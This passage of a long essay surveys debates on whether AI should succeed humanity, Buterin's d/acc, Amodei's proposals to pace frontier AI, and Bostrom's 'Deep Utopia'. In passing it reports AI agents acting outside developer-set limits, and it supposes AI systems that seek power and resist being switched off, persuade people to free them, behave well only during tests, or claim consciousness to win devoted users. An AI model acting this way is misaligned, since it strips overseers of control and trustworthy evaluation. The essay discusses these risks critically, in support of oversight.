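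The AI researcher Nina Panickssery has a more personal objection. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological bodies, but she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently. She would accept very gradual change, in which each generation gives birth to the next and approves of it. She contrasts chimpanzees evolving into humans with chimpanzees raising llamas that become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over.

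One of her critics answered that an evolved preference doesn't by itself justify acting on it, because nature has also given him a strong urge to hurt people who oppose him, and he works hard to suppress it. But people suppress that urge because acting on it harms someone, whereas a wish for grandchildren usually harms nobody. It would harm someone only if digital persons already existed and needed the same resources.

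A better objection is that family feeling fades over generations. After ten generations, a descendant has on average less than a thousandth of your genes and may not know your name. Panickssery would presumably answer that nobody has to love people so far in the future, because it is enough for each generation to love the next.

### What the last generation would lose

Shiller's argument works only if replacement would harm living people comparatively little. Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives a reason to doubt this. The "afterlife" in his title is the life of other people on Earth after we die. He asks you to imagine that you will live a long life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Nothing in your own life changes, yet many of your projects would probably seem pointless. You would have little reason, for example, to look for a cancer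 treatment that will take fifty years to develop.

You might be upset only because people you love would die in the collision, so Scheffler adds a second case, similar to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. The whole human race becomes infertile, but everyone now alive lives out a normal life. He expects that people would still despair. He concludes that we depend on future strangers more than we realise, because much of what we do makes sense only as part of a history that continues after us. If he is right, the last generation of humans would lose a great deal, and Shiller's principle would no longer imply that they should accept that loss.

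Scheffler's evidence is his prediction of how people would feel, and some might enjoy their lives much as before. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, accepts the prediction but denies that the future strangers we care about have to be human. The infertility case shows that we care about people unrelated to us. Danaher argues that the important thing is for our successors to share our ways of thinking and our values, and to continue our science, art and moral progress. Artificial offspring could do this, and might do it better, because they would be less vulnerable to disease and other disasters that could end the project.

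Danaher's argument is much more favorable to humans than Shiller's. He wants artificial offspring because they would make our own lives more meaningful, and he is happy for people to keep having children too. He also requires the offspring to be similar to us. A mind that outgrew every human concern, as Faggella's successor might, could not serve this purpose. Even similar minds would not preserve the meaning of all human work. The cancer researcher would still find her work pointless if her successors could not get cancer, and a midwife could not pass on her skills to beings that are never born.

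### The traits of an acceptable successor

Alexander doesn't insist that the future must be human, but he wants to know what would replace us. In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we couldn't understand, and remember us fondly. In his pessimistic story, a single unconscious system turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects an outcome between the two, and lists the traits that would make him more willing to accept it.

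He puts consciousness first, because without it there might be nobody for whom the future went well. He also wants the successors to be distinct individuals, though it isn't clear whether millions of copies of one AI would be more like a nation or a single mind. He hopes they will have art, philosophy and curiosity too. Almost any AI would study physics because it is useful, but human music may be a by-product of how our brains happen to work, and an AI optimised for one goal might have nothing like it.

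Alexander thinks some of these traits may come easily. To him, AI already seems on track to produce many separate individuals, and consciousness might turn out to be a basic feature of information processing. But he doesn't expect that AI will by default be the kind he would willingly leave the future to. To produce that kind, people would have to learn to shape an AI's character reliably, which they would also have to do before they could trust an AI with decisions about humanity's fate. If he is right, people who hope for a worthy successor have as much reason to support alignment research as people who want AI to remain a tool. Samuel reports that some successionists instead think it wrong to align AI with human values, because machines could become our moral superiors. But a machine that nobody has tried to make good could also turn out much worse than we are.

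Consciousness would be the hardest trait to check. Shiller argues that if neurons control what we do and engineers can copy their function, artificial minds could behave just as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that they feel as we do. Danaher points out that we can't observe anyone else's experiences and already use behaviour to judge whether others are conscious. He thinks we should worry no more about unconscious machines than about the possibility that all future humans will secretly be unconscious.

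An AI's description of pain is much weaker evidence that it feels pain than a person's would be. People have good reason to think others feel pain when they cry out, because human brains are alike and came about in the same way. An AI that has learned from billions of human sentences would describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any.

Someone who adds up wellbeing may favor replacement even when unsure whether the digital persons are conscious. In the village example, replacement yields 7,500 units for the villagers, plus 142,500 for the digital persons if they are conscious. Its expected total exceeds the alternative's 32,000 as long as the chance that they are conscious is above about 17 percent. If that chance is still below half, the villagers would be staking their whole future on a bet they would probably lose.

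Waiting can be better if the villagers can learn more in the meantime. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the machines are conscious, and the village has ten more generations ahead of it. Immediate replacement yields 245,000 units on average. If the villagers instead have one more generation of children, who find out whether the machines are conscious before deciding, the average is 265,500. The gain comes from not replacing people with machines that feel nothing. So even on the impersonal view, a long future is a reason for patience, because a species that has died out can't correct its mistake. The advantage disappears if nobody ever learns how to detect consciousness.

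### Who would have to agree

Shiller and Sutton both want replacement to be voluntary, but that would be extremely hard to achieve. Suppose 99 percent of people chose to have no children, and the remaining 82 million had three per couple and raised them to do the same. At the growth rate used earlier for families of that size, there would be more than 8 billion people again after 13 generations, or about 390 years. As long as even a small minority wants children and can support them, humanity won't die out by choice. A successionist who insists on consent therefore has to accept that humans will probably remain, because replacing them all would at some point require overruling somebody.

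Consent can also be less free than it looks. People might have fewer children because AI companions are more agreeable than spouses, or because automated firms have made land and housing too expensive for families. Nobody would have forced them, but the companies selling the companions or buying the land would have influenced the outcome far more than the people living with it.

Future humans can't give or refuse consent, and on the person-affecting view we don't wrong people by failing to create them. Only people alive now can object. No vote or treaty has given AI companies permission to build a replacement for humanity, and Samuel thinks most people would find the idea repugnant. If she is right, their objection should matter even to successionists who care only about satisfying preferences, at least while humans hold most of the preferences that exist.

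### Why the idea attracts people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who described gradual disempowerment, has asked why successionist ideas spread, apart from whether they are true. He thinks they relieve two discomforts. Many people who develop AI know the argument that it could end in catastrophe, but they continue to work on it and want to see themselves as good. They may also be sad to think that machines may soon surpass everything they are proud of. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir lets them see their work as heroic and the loss as progress.

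According to Kulveit, people can assemble a story of AI as humanity's successor from familiar ideas. These include the views that humans are cruel and destructive, that moral concern should extend to ever more kinds of beings, and that history is moving towards a fixed end. He adds that AI systems may spread the story themselves, because chatbots that claim to be conscious and talk of a shared destiny can win devoted users.

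This might explain some of the enthusiasm that Samuel saw in New York, but it doesn't refute anyone's argument. One could similarly say that people who fear AI enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. Kulveit says openly that he considers successionism false and dangerous, and he gives separate reasons, including that people alive today have no right to make an irreversible decision for everyone who might come after them. His explanation also fits some believers better than others. Shiller, for example, had no AI product to feel guilty about, and he published his argument in a bioethics journal five years before ChatGPT appeared.

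Kulveit's account makes a testable prediction. If successionism mainly relieves guilt, it should be more common among people who build advanced AI than among people who know as much about the subject but work elsewhere. A survey comparing the two groups would have to account for the possibility that people who already welcomed a machine successor were more likely to take jobs building one.

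## Optimism with conditions in Buterin and Amodei

Vitalik Buterin and Dario Amodei want rapid progress, but they don't want AI to replace humanity. They want people to have a say in the future, and neither relies on markets or evolution to ensure this. Both have a stake in what they propose. Several of Buterin's remedies use the kind of cryptography behind Ethereum and other blockchains, which are shared public records that no single company controls. Amodei proposes rules for an industry in which his company, Anthropic, is one of the leaders.

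### Why Buterin thinks AI is different

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, accepts much of Andreessen's manifesto, published a month earlier. He argues that the last century's gains in life expectancy far outweigh even the deaths from two world wars. He thinks delaying technology in general by a decade would be extremely harmful, and he considers American drug regulators far too slow. But he denies that progress automatically fixes the problems it creates, and he credits past successes to deliberate effort rather than to Andreessen's "techno-capital machine". The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because decades of public concern moved engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

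Buterin puts AI in a much smaller class than ordinary inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake people and become the planet's dominant species. His precedents include humans surpassing monkeys and multicellular life surpassing single cells. People who dismiss fears about AI often call it just another technology, like the telephone or the printing press, and pessimists were wrong about those. If Buterin is right, the pessimists' poor record on earlier inventions is weak evidence about AI.

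Buterin worries that AI could cause human extinction. He argues that a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so it might come into conflict with people without hating them. He admits that this reasoning is speculative. He also cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average, an estimate based on opinion rather than measurement.

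Buterin's other great fear is dictatorship. Even harsh rulers used to have limited attention, so their opponents could hide. AI could let a ruler watch everyone at once, and an army of robots would never refuse an order. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that 500 people could control a whole country with similar tools.

### People as pets

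Buterin asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. The most common answer by far was the Culture, a rich interstellar society in a series of novels by Iain Banks. Machines called Minds run the society, and humans live in comfort for about 400 years. Buterin objects that the Minds make all the important decisions and the human characters mostly carry out their plans. He finds it hard to imagine a friendly world dominated by superintelligence where humans are "anything other than pets".

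Some people would accept that. A well-loved dog has a good life by a hedonist's standard, but it can't choose its owner or leave, and its comfort lasts only as long as the owner stays kind. Buterin objects to this lack of control, so even a guarantee of permanent kindness wouldn't satisfy him.

In *Star Trek*, by contrast, intelligent computers obey human officers. Buterin thinks such an arrangement wouldn't last. If you were legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could talk to the child for a long time, he argues, you could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting you free. The comparison assumes that the machine wants to be free. But Buterin also argues that people would come under pressure to give up control even if every machine were obedient, because a civilisation that left decisions to its machines would outperform one that insisted on human control.

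### Four kinds of defence

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers, and he prefers protection that doesn't depend on a powerful central authority. His favourite example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion hard and helped a country with weak central government and frequent referendums survive among stronger neighbours. He wants technology to give other places similar protection.

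| Field | Main threats | Defences he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and broken supply chains | Resilient infrastructure, satellite internet, self-sufficient settlements |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection, vaccines that people can make locally |
| Cyber | Hacking and surveillance | Secure chips and operating systems, blockchains, zero-knowledge proofs |
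| Information | Scams and falsehoods | Community Notes, prediction markets, software that warns of fraud |

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a voter could prove that she is a citizen who hasn't voted yet without revealing who she is. Community Notes adds a correction to a post on X when users who normally disagree approve the correction. Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence because everyone can agree that a thief who empties a wallet is the attacker, whereas people often disagree about who is spreading lies.

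Good defences can also reduce the need for coercion. If the air in every building were clean enough to stop most infections, governments would have less reason to close schools or order people to stay at home.

Buterin concedes that none of this deals with superintelligence. One common proposal is a single international project that builds it under careful supervision. In online polls, he asked people whether they would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI for a decade or delay it by a decade for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, whichever group he named. The polls were small and mainly reached his followers, so they are weak evidence of public opinion, but they show that an audience keen on technology can prefer a delay to a monopoly.

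Another proposal is to have many competing AIs that keep one another in check. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. The share of the network that ran on one program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent only after people worked to reduce it. He also thinks that even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs would leave humans as their pets.

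### Tools that extend thought

Buterin hopes that people will use AI to think better instead of letting it think for them. Most image generators take one instruction and do everything else, but he prefers a program in which an artist and an AI revise a draft together. He also likes a design called the Open Agency Architecture, which splits planning, acting and interpreting information into separate parts so that people can give feedback in between.

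These tools would not be enough against a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. Buterin's later steps are brain-computer interfaces, biological improvements to the brain and, eventually, uploading minds to computers. He wants open-source groups to lead the work, because an interface that reads from and writes to people's minds would be dangerous for a company to own.

Buterin has kept returning to the more ordinary parts of this plan. In a May 2026 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. They also discuss the danger of relying too much on automated systems.

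The early steps clearly augment humans, but uploading might replace them. The plan also does little for people who refuse implants. If Buterin is right that unenhanced humans can't compete with superintelligence, those who refuse would become pets of enhanced humans rather than of machines.

### The debate with Verdon

In 2026 Buterin debated Verdon on a podcast from Andreessen's firm. Eddy Lazzarin, the technology chief of the firm's crypto arm, and the software founder Shaw Walters also took part. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) aired on 25 March, and the firm released the discussion again in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The discussion ranged from thermodynamics to whether cryptography could help people and AI systems trust one another. Buterin and Verdon had already taken positions on the three questions that bear most on the place of humans.

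**Can anyone steer acceleration?** The podcast's summary describes e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward, and d/acc as the view that people must accelerate carefully or risk losing control. Verdon's theory is that the universe favours growth, so people who resist it get left behind. In a February 2026 post quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), Buterin wrote that he favours "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". The history of solar power and the ozone layer supports him, since people changed which technologies succeeded without stopping progress. But those were favourable cases, because no country expected that giving up ozone-damaging spray cans would make it lose a war.

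Verdon worries mainly that a cartel of companies and officials will concentrate power. Buterin fears both concentrated power and loss of control over AI, and does not think that avoiding one prevents the other. Both men value open-source software and dispersed power, but they disagree about whether competition can keep power dispersed.

Buterin explained his doubt on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. If every AI grows exponentially, the leader keeps the same proportional lead. If growth itself speeds up as AI improves, a small lead widens. Suppose one system has an ability of 1.1 and its rival 1.0, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its ability. When the rival reaches 2, the leader is at 2.4, and when the rival reaches 10, the leader is at 110. Verdon told Fridman that he expected steady exponential growth, so he has less reason to worry about this. The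 dispute therefore depends partly on how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement and whether rivals can copy the leader's discoveries.

Buterin and Verdon both expect people to merge with AI to some degree. But if a purely artificial society outgrew one of augmented humans, Verdon's goal of maximal growth would favour the artificial one. Buterin would count that outcome as a failure, because he wants humans to keep real power over the world even if that means somewhat slower growth.

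### A century of medicine in a decade

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what could go right once "powerful AI" exists. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The essay covers biology, neuroscience, economic development, government, and work and meaning. Its best-known prediction is that AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years (quoted in Asimov Press, *Levers for Biological Progress*). Amodei expects this to bring treatments for nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and perhaps to double the human lifespan.

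His reasoning starts from the observation that a few discoveries drive much of biology, and that the same small group of researchers often makes several of them. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, so a large supply of skilled artificial researchers should produce more discoveries. But he doesn't think intelligence alone solves everything, and he lists five limits on speed:

- **The pace of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and machines take time to build.
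- **Missing data.** Cleverness can't always make up for measurements that nobody has taken.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a superintelligence could not predict them far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow the spread of useful inventions.
- **The laws of physics.** No amount of intelligence will let anything travel faster than light.

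Amodei thinks AI will find ways around some of these limits, such as experiments that don't need live animals. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year", in a passage that Lockwood quotes and agrees with. These views are consistent because people can do some work in parallel but must do other work in order. If a cure takes five year-long experiments, and each depends on the last, it takes five years however many researchers there are. But a thousand such projects can run at the same time, so five years could bring a thousand cures even though one year would bring none.

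Clinical trials may also need fewer patients if AI designs better drugs. If 20 percent of patients die without treatment, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that cuts the death rate to 18 percent. They need about 75 in each group if the drug cuts it to 5 percent. Amodei argues in general terms that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. More effective drugs would help least with trials for ageing, because researchers would need decades to see whether a drug adds twenty years to people's lives, unless they found an early sign that reliably predicted it.

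### Amodei's answer on work and meaning

Amodei says much less about what people would do in this future. He argues that a task doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't mind. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. This may be right, but meaning is only one of the things people get from work, and the argument doesn't address how they would live without wages.

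Amodei expects comparative advantage to keep people employed for a while, but he thinks AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system will stop making sense. He mentions a large universal basic income as one part of an answer. A stranger possibility is an economy run by AI systems that distribute resources to people. The systems would decide what to reward in people, using judgment ultimately derived from human values. He doesn't recommend either idea and says society will have to work out the answer through discussion and experiment.

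The second possibility is very close to what Buterin fears. Like pets, people who live on rewards from machines for behaviour the machines approve of have no secure claim on what the economy produces, even if the machines care about them.

In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, Amodei explains that his earlier essay described a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed". He did not mean it as a forecast of what will happen by default. He wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, which he thought both accelerationists and AI safety advocates had failed to do.

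### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that addressing the risks would take more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, for two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, which he thinks could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Also, in several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set.

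He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government help because they are legally difficult.
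3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei does not call for a halt to training models. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak systems available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

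Industry leaders voiced support. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the full plan. Governments were less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

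Amodei (2026) made the proposal more specific in a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, and to control the general pace of advance. Amodei still considers a complete pause impossible and undesirable. He defends what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts a good safety practice and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers.

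### Whether defence keeps up with attack

Both visions rely on defenders having enough time and the right tools. For pandemics, Buterin's case is strong because a defence doesn't have to be perfect. If each infected person would infect three others, clean air that blocks 70 percent of infections lowers that to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. This works whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory, and nobody has to identify the attacker. But if each person would otherwise infect ten others, they would still infect three, so an attacker who could design such a pathogen would get past that defence unless vaccines arrived quickly.

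It is less clear whether AI favours defenders in computer security. An AI that finds weaknesses in software helps the defender who uses it first, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI. But a hospital with old equipment may take months to install a repair, while an attacker can use the weakness the same day. Speeding up defensive research therefore isn't enough unless ordinary institutions can adopt the results. Buterin also admits that many tools can be used for both attack and defence, so governments and funders would often disagree about what to speed up.

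The four fields also don't address gradual disempowerment, because they protect people from attackers and disempowerment can happen without one. A woman may have clean air, a secure phone and reliable news and still lose her job and her political influence because a machine is cheaper. To prevent this, Buterin has to rely mostly on his plan to extend human thought.

### Whether people can stay in charge

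Speed is a problem for that plan. Suppose an AI finishes a task of 100 steps in 100 seconds. If a person has to approve every tenth step and takes a minute each time, the task takes 700 seconds. A brain-computer interface could send her answer in milliseconds, but it would save little time, since she spends most of the minute thinking. Approving only the final result would cut the total to 160 seconds, but then she would have to judge a long chain of reasoning she hadn't followed.

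People sometimes control others who know far more than they do. A hospital's board can dismiss a brilliant surgeon even if none of its members could operate. But the board can ask other surgeons for advice, and the surgeon depends on the hospital for her living and can go to prison for a serious crime. Embedded evaluators might supply some of this outside judgment for AI. They would need tools that reveal a model's actual goals, because a system more capable than its examiners could learn to behave well during tests.

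Amodei thinks that careful developers can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness would make AI more dangerous, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, companies could compete to meet the highest existing standards and still lose control. No one has yet tested either view on a system that outperforms people at everything.

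### Competition and the time a lead can buy

Even if people could stay in charge of AI, they might lose to rivals who gave up control. Buterin makes this point about civilisations, and Amodei insists that a slowdown in AI development must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei backs restrictions on advanced chips for China and stronger protection against the theft of models.

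If American companies were nine months ahead and slowed to half speed without China's agreement, Chinese companies would catch up after 18 months. The Americans would have made nine months' worth of progress in that time, and the Chinese 18. The slowdown would have delayed the most advanced AI by nine months, the length of the original lead. So if Amodei wants an extra year or two, he needs either a lead of that length or China's cooperation. Chip restrictions can lengthen the lead, but they also make cooperation harder, as the reaction of the Global Times suggests.

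Buterin has suggested a way to slow AI development everywhere at once. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) summarises his January 2025 proposal, which begins with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, governments could order a "soft pause" that cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Industrial AI chips would run only while international bodies regularly signed an authorisation. Each signature would cover every chip or none, so no country could keep its own chips running while its rivals' were shut off. But the major powers would have to agree to this before the emergency, and a country that made its own chips could leave the mechanism out.

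In late 2026 Buterin seemed to want AI slowed but to doubt that anyone could do it. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported in early November that he considered it hopeless to try to slow AI and feared that safety would come to mean the dominance of a few. Less than a week later, Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported that he supported slowing the race to build data centres. He may think that nobody can stop AI but that slower growth in computing power would still help.

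### The cost of caution

Accelerationists reply that delay kills people. Amodei takes this argument seriously because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Barnett's method of weighing delay against extinction applies here. If AI medicine would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would result in about 30 million more deaths, or 0.4 percent of everyone alive. For people alive today, the delay would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

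The answer depends heavily on how large the danger is. If the chance of extinction is 5 percent, the low end of the survey that Buterin cites, the extra year would have to remove only about a thirteenth of that risk to be justified. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the delay would not be justified even if it removed the danger completely. The figure of 30 million is probably too high for Amodei's proposal, because researchers could keep using existing models to look for cures while companies slowed the development of new ones.

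The accelerationists' other complaint is that caution concentrates power. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits and resident evaluators, while a small rival may not be able to. An agreement among the leading companies to limit their own progress also looks much like the cartel Verdon fears, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed such an agreement. Governments could partly address this objection by applying the rules only to the largest and most capable systems.

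Musk's version of pacing would make the problem worse. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. The companies would then have far better AI than anyone who might want to check them. Amodei's evaluators could at least tell outsiders that this was happening, but they couldn't give the public equal access.

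In his 2023 essay, Buterin raised the possibility of banning the most advanced research for everyone, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and requiring developers to publish the models that remained legal. This would spread power more widely than a licensing system. But nobody can recall a published model if it turns out to help people make weapons, so by the reasoning behind d/acc, air filters, vaccines and secure software would have to be in place first.

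## Whether people would flourish if machines did everything

Suppose the dangers in the earlier sections never materialise, and people survive, free from oppression, with a secure share of what the machines produce. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what they would then live for. He calls their situation "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that most earlier utopias were less extreme. In those, people still fell ill but had good free hospitals, and goods were scarce but the government shared them fairly.

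Bostrom doesn't recommend a world where machines do everything, but he says in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, that he is ultimately optimistic about it. He adds that people might have to give up some of their values to live there.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. In *shallow redundancy*, they no longer have to work for a living. A nurse who loses her job to a machine still has to exercise to stay fit, study to learn Italian, and look after her daughter. Bostrom thinks people could handle this with a "leisure culture", in which schools prepare children for conversation, sport, art and enjoying nature instead of for jobs. In a review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) finds this part persuasive and praises its historical examples.

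In *deep redundancy*, the nurse's other efforts become unnecessary too. Tiny robots condition her muscles while she sleeps. An AI edits her brain, and she wakes up speaking Italian. A robot parent comforts and teaches her daughter better than she can. Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He wonders whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs" without these necessities.

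The two kinds of redundancy might arrive at very different times. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom explains that to download a skill into a brain, a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging anything else. He considers this a task for mature superintelligence, so until then people will still have to read difficult books to understand them.

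### Five lines of defence

Bostrom proposes what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure, which he thinks intellectuals dismiss too easily and which may be the most important of the five. Boredom and despair are feelings, so a technology that controlled feelings could remove them. But it would not provide the things people value that aren't feelings, as Nozick argued with his experience machine.

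The second line is the quality or "texture" of experience. Someone might enjoy a beautiful landscape or a proof, and mental enhancement might let her appreciate quantum physics as easily as a song. Such experiences add understanding to pleasure, but she is still only observing.

Even if machines did everything, people could still take part in activities they do for their own sake. They dance or sing with friends without trying to achieve anything, so they lose nothing if a machine dances better. But only some activities are like this, and much of the satisfaction in building a boat, for example, comes from trying to make it float.

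Bostrom's fourth line of defense against purposelessness is *artificial purpose*, a goal that people adopt so that they can pursue it. A golfer has no need for the ball to be in the hole, but she makes that her goal and accepts a rule against carrying the ball there. People in Bostrom's utopia would similarly rule out asking an AI for help. Artificial purposes can provide difficulty, skill and the risk of failure, but they are easy to abandon. A golfer who is tired of losing can go home, but a nurse's patients need care whether or not she wants to continue.

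Finally, ties to culture and other people can create purposes that nobody simply made up. If Ben wants Anna to write his wedding speech herself, and Anna cares about what Ben wants, she has a real reason to write it even if an AI could write a better one. Many traditions also require human participants. A religious community, for example, wouldn't think it had kept a festival if robots had performed the rites. Bostrom believes a parent might matter in the same way, because a perfect robot substitute would break an existing relationship even if the child never noticed.

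This is the strongest of the five, because the goal itself includes human involvement. But it depends on people still wanting things from one another. Bostrom accepts that AI companions may become more charming than most friends, and he isn't sure that preferring human company is more than a habit of his generation. The purposes can also become hollow. A father may ask his small son to stir a batter that is already mixed, and the boy is proud to help until he realises why his father asked. Anna would be in the boy's position if Ben wanted the speech only to give her something to do.

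Bostrom adds that people today may overlook "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which the sun's brightness hides during the day. He may be right, but nobody yet knows whether such values would be enough to fill a life.

### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits raised a similar problem in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient means of reaching that goal, and players accept them because they want to play.

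Suits then imagined a society where machines meet every need and all knowledge is available on request. A man who builds a house there is choosing a slow way to get something he could have at once, and so is a scientist who investigates a question instead of looking up the answer. Both are playing games, even if they don't call it that. Suits concluded that game playing is the ideal of existence, because it is what people would still do if they didn't need to do anything. But he also feared that many people would find life worthless once they realised they were only playing.

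Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, is more hopeful. He thinks paid work is bad for most people and wants machines to take it over. He is much more worried about automation in the rest of life. He thinks it could block achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, manipulate them, and turn them into passive recipients of benefits. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he says automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world.

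One remedy is for people to remain useful by merging with machines. Danaher sees some value in this "cyborg utopia", especially in new senses and the exploration of space. But he expects workers to compete for implants as they now compete for qualifications, which would make the worst features of the job market worse. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he also objects that cyborgs would depend too much on technology and would still have to work.

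Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia". He calls an activity virtual if people follow rules they know to be arbitrary, so chess on a wooden board qualifies even though it involves no headset or computer. Players can master skills and treat one another well or badly, and they can always invent new games. People who disagree about the ideal society could also live in different simulated worlds, which would avoid quarrels over land. Danaher expects people to keep their friends and families and to keep helping their neighbours.

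His proposal deals well with the loss of achievement but less well with his other worries. A person who spends her days in a world that machines maintain is easier to manipulate, and she may understand the world outside even less. Games restore the link between action and result only inside the game, so she still needs some share in political power to affect what happens outside it.

### Chess after the machines

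Something like this has already happened in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have moved further ahead of humans since. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The best programs are rated above 3,600, but they earned those ratings against other programs, so the comparison is rough. With a gap of 750 points, the human would expect to score about 1.3 points in 100 games.

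Yet people play more chess than they did before computers could beat the best players. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, after a boom that began with the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Far more people watch Magnus Carlsen play than watch games between programs that would easily beat him. Players also improve by studying with programs. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players had made better and more original moves since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

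Chess players who secretly use a program face bans, because spectators and opponents want to know what a person can do unaided. Top-level correspondence chess allows programs, and nearly all its games now end in draws. Amodei's remark that most people aren't the best in the world at anything also applies to chess. A club player whose rating rises from 1,400 to 1,500 was never going to beat Kasparov, so she lost nothing when Deep Blue beat him.

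It did matter to some top players. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

Chess is good evidence that a skill can keep its appeal after machines surpass it, but it is a favourable case because nobody ever needed chess moves. No one is worse off when a person plays a weaker move than a program would, but a patient is worse off with a human doctor when a program would make a better diagnosis, so people could practise medicine as a game only with imaginary patients. Almost all chess players are also needed somewhere else, by an employer or a child, so the game has never had to provide the whole purpose of their lives.

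### Meaning without usefulness

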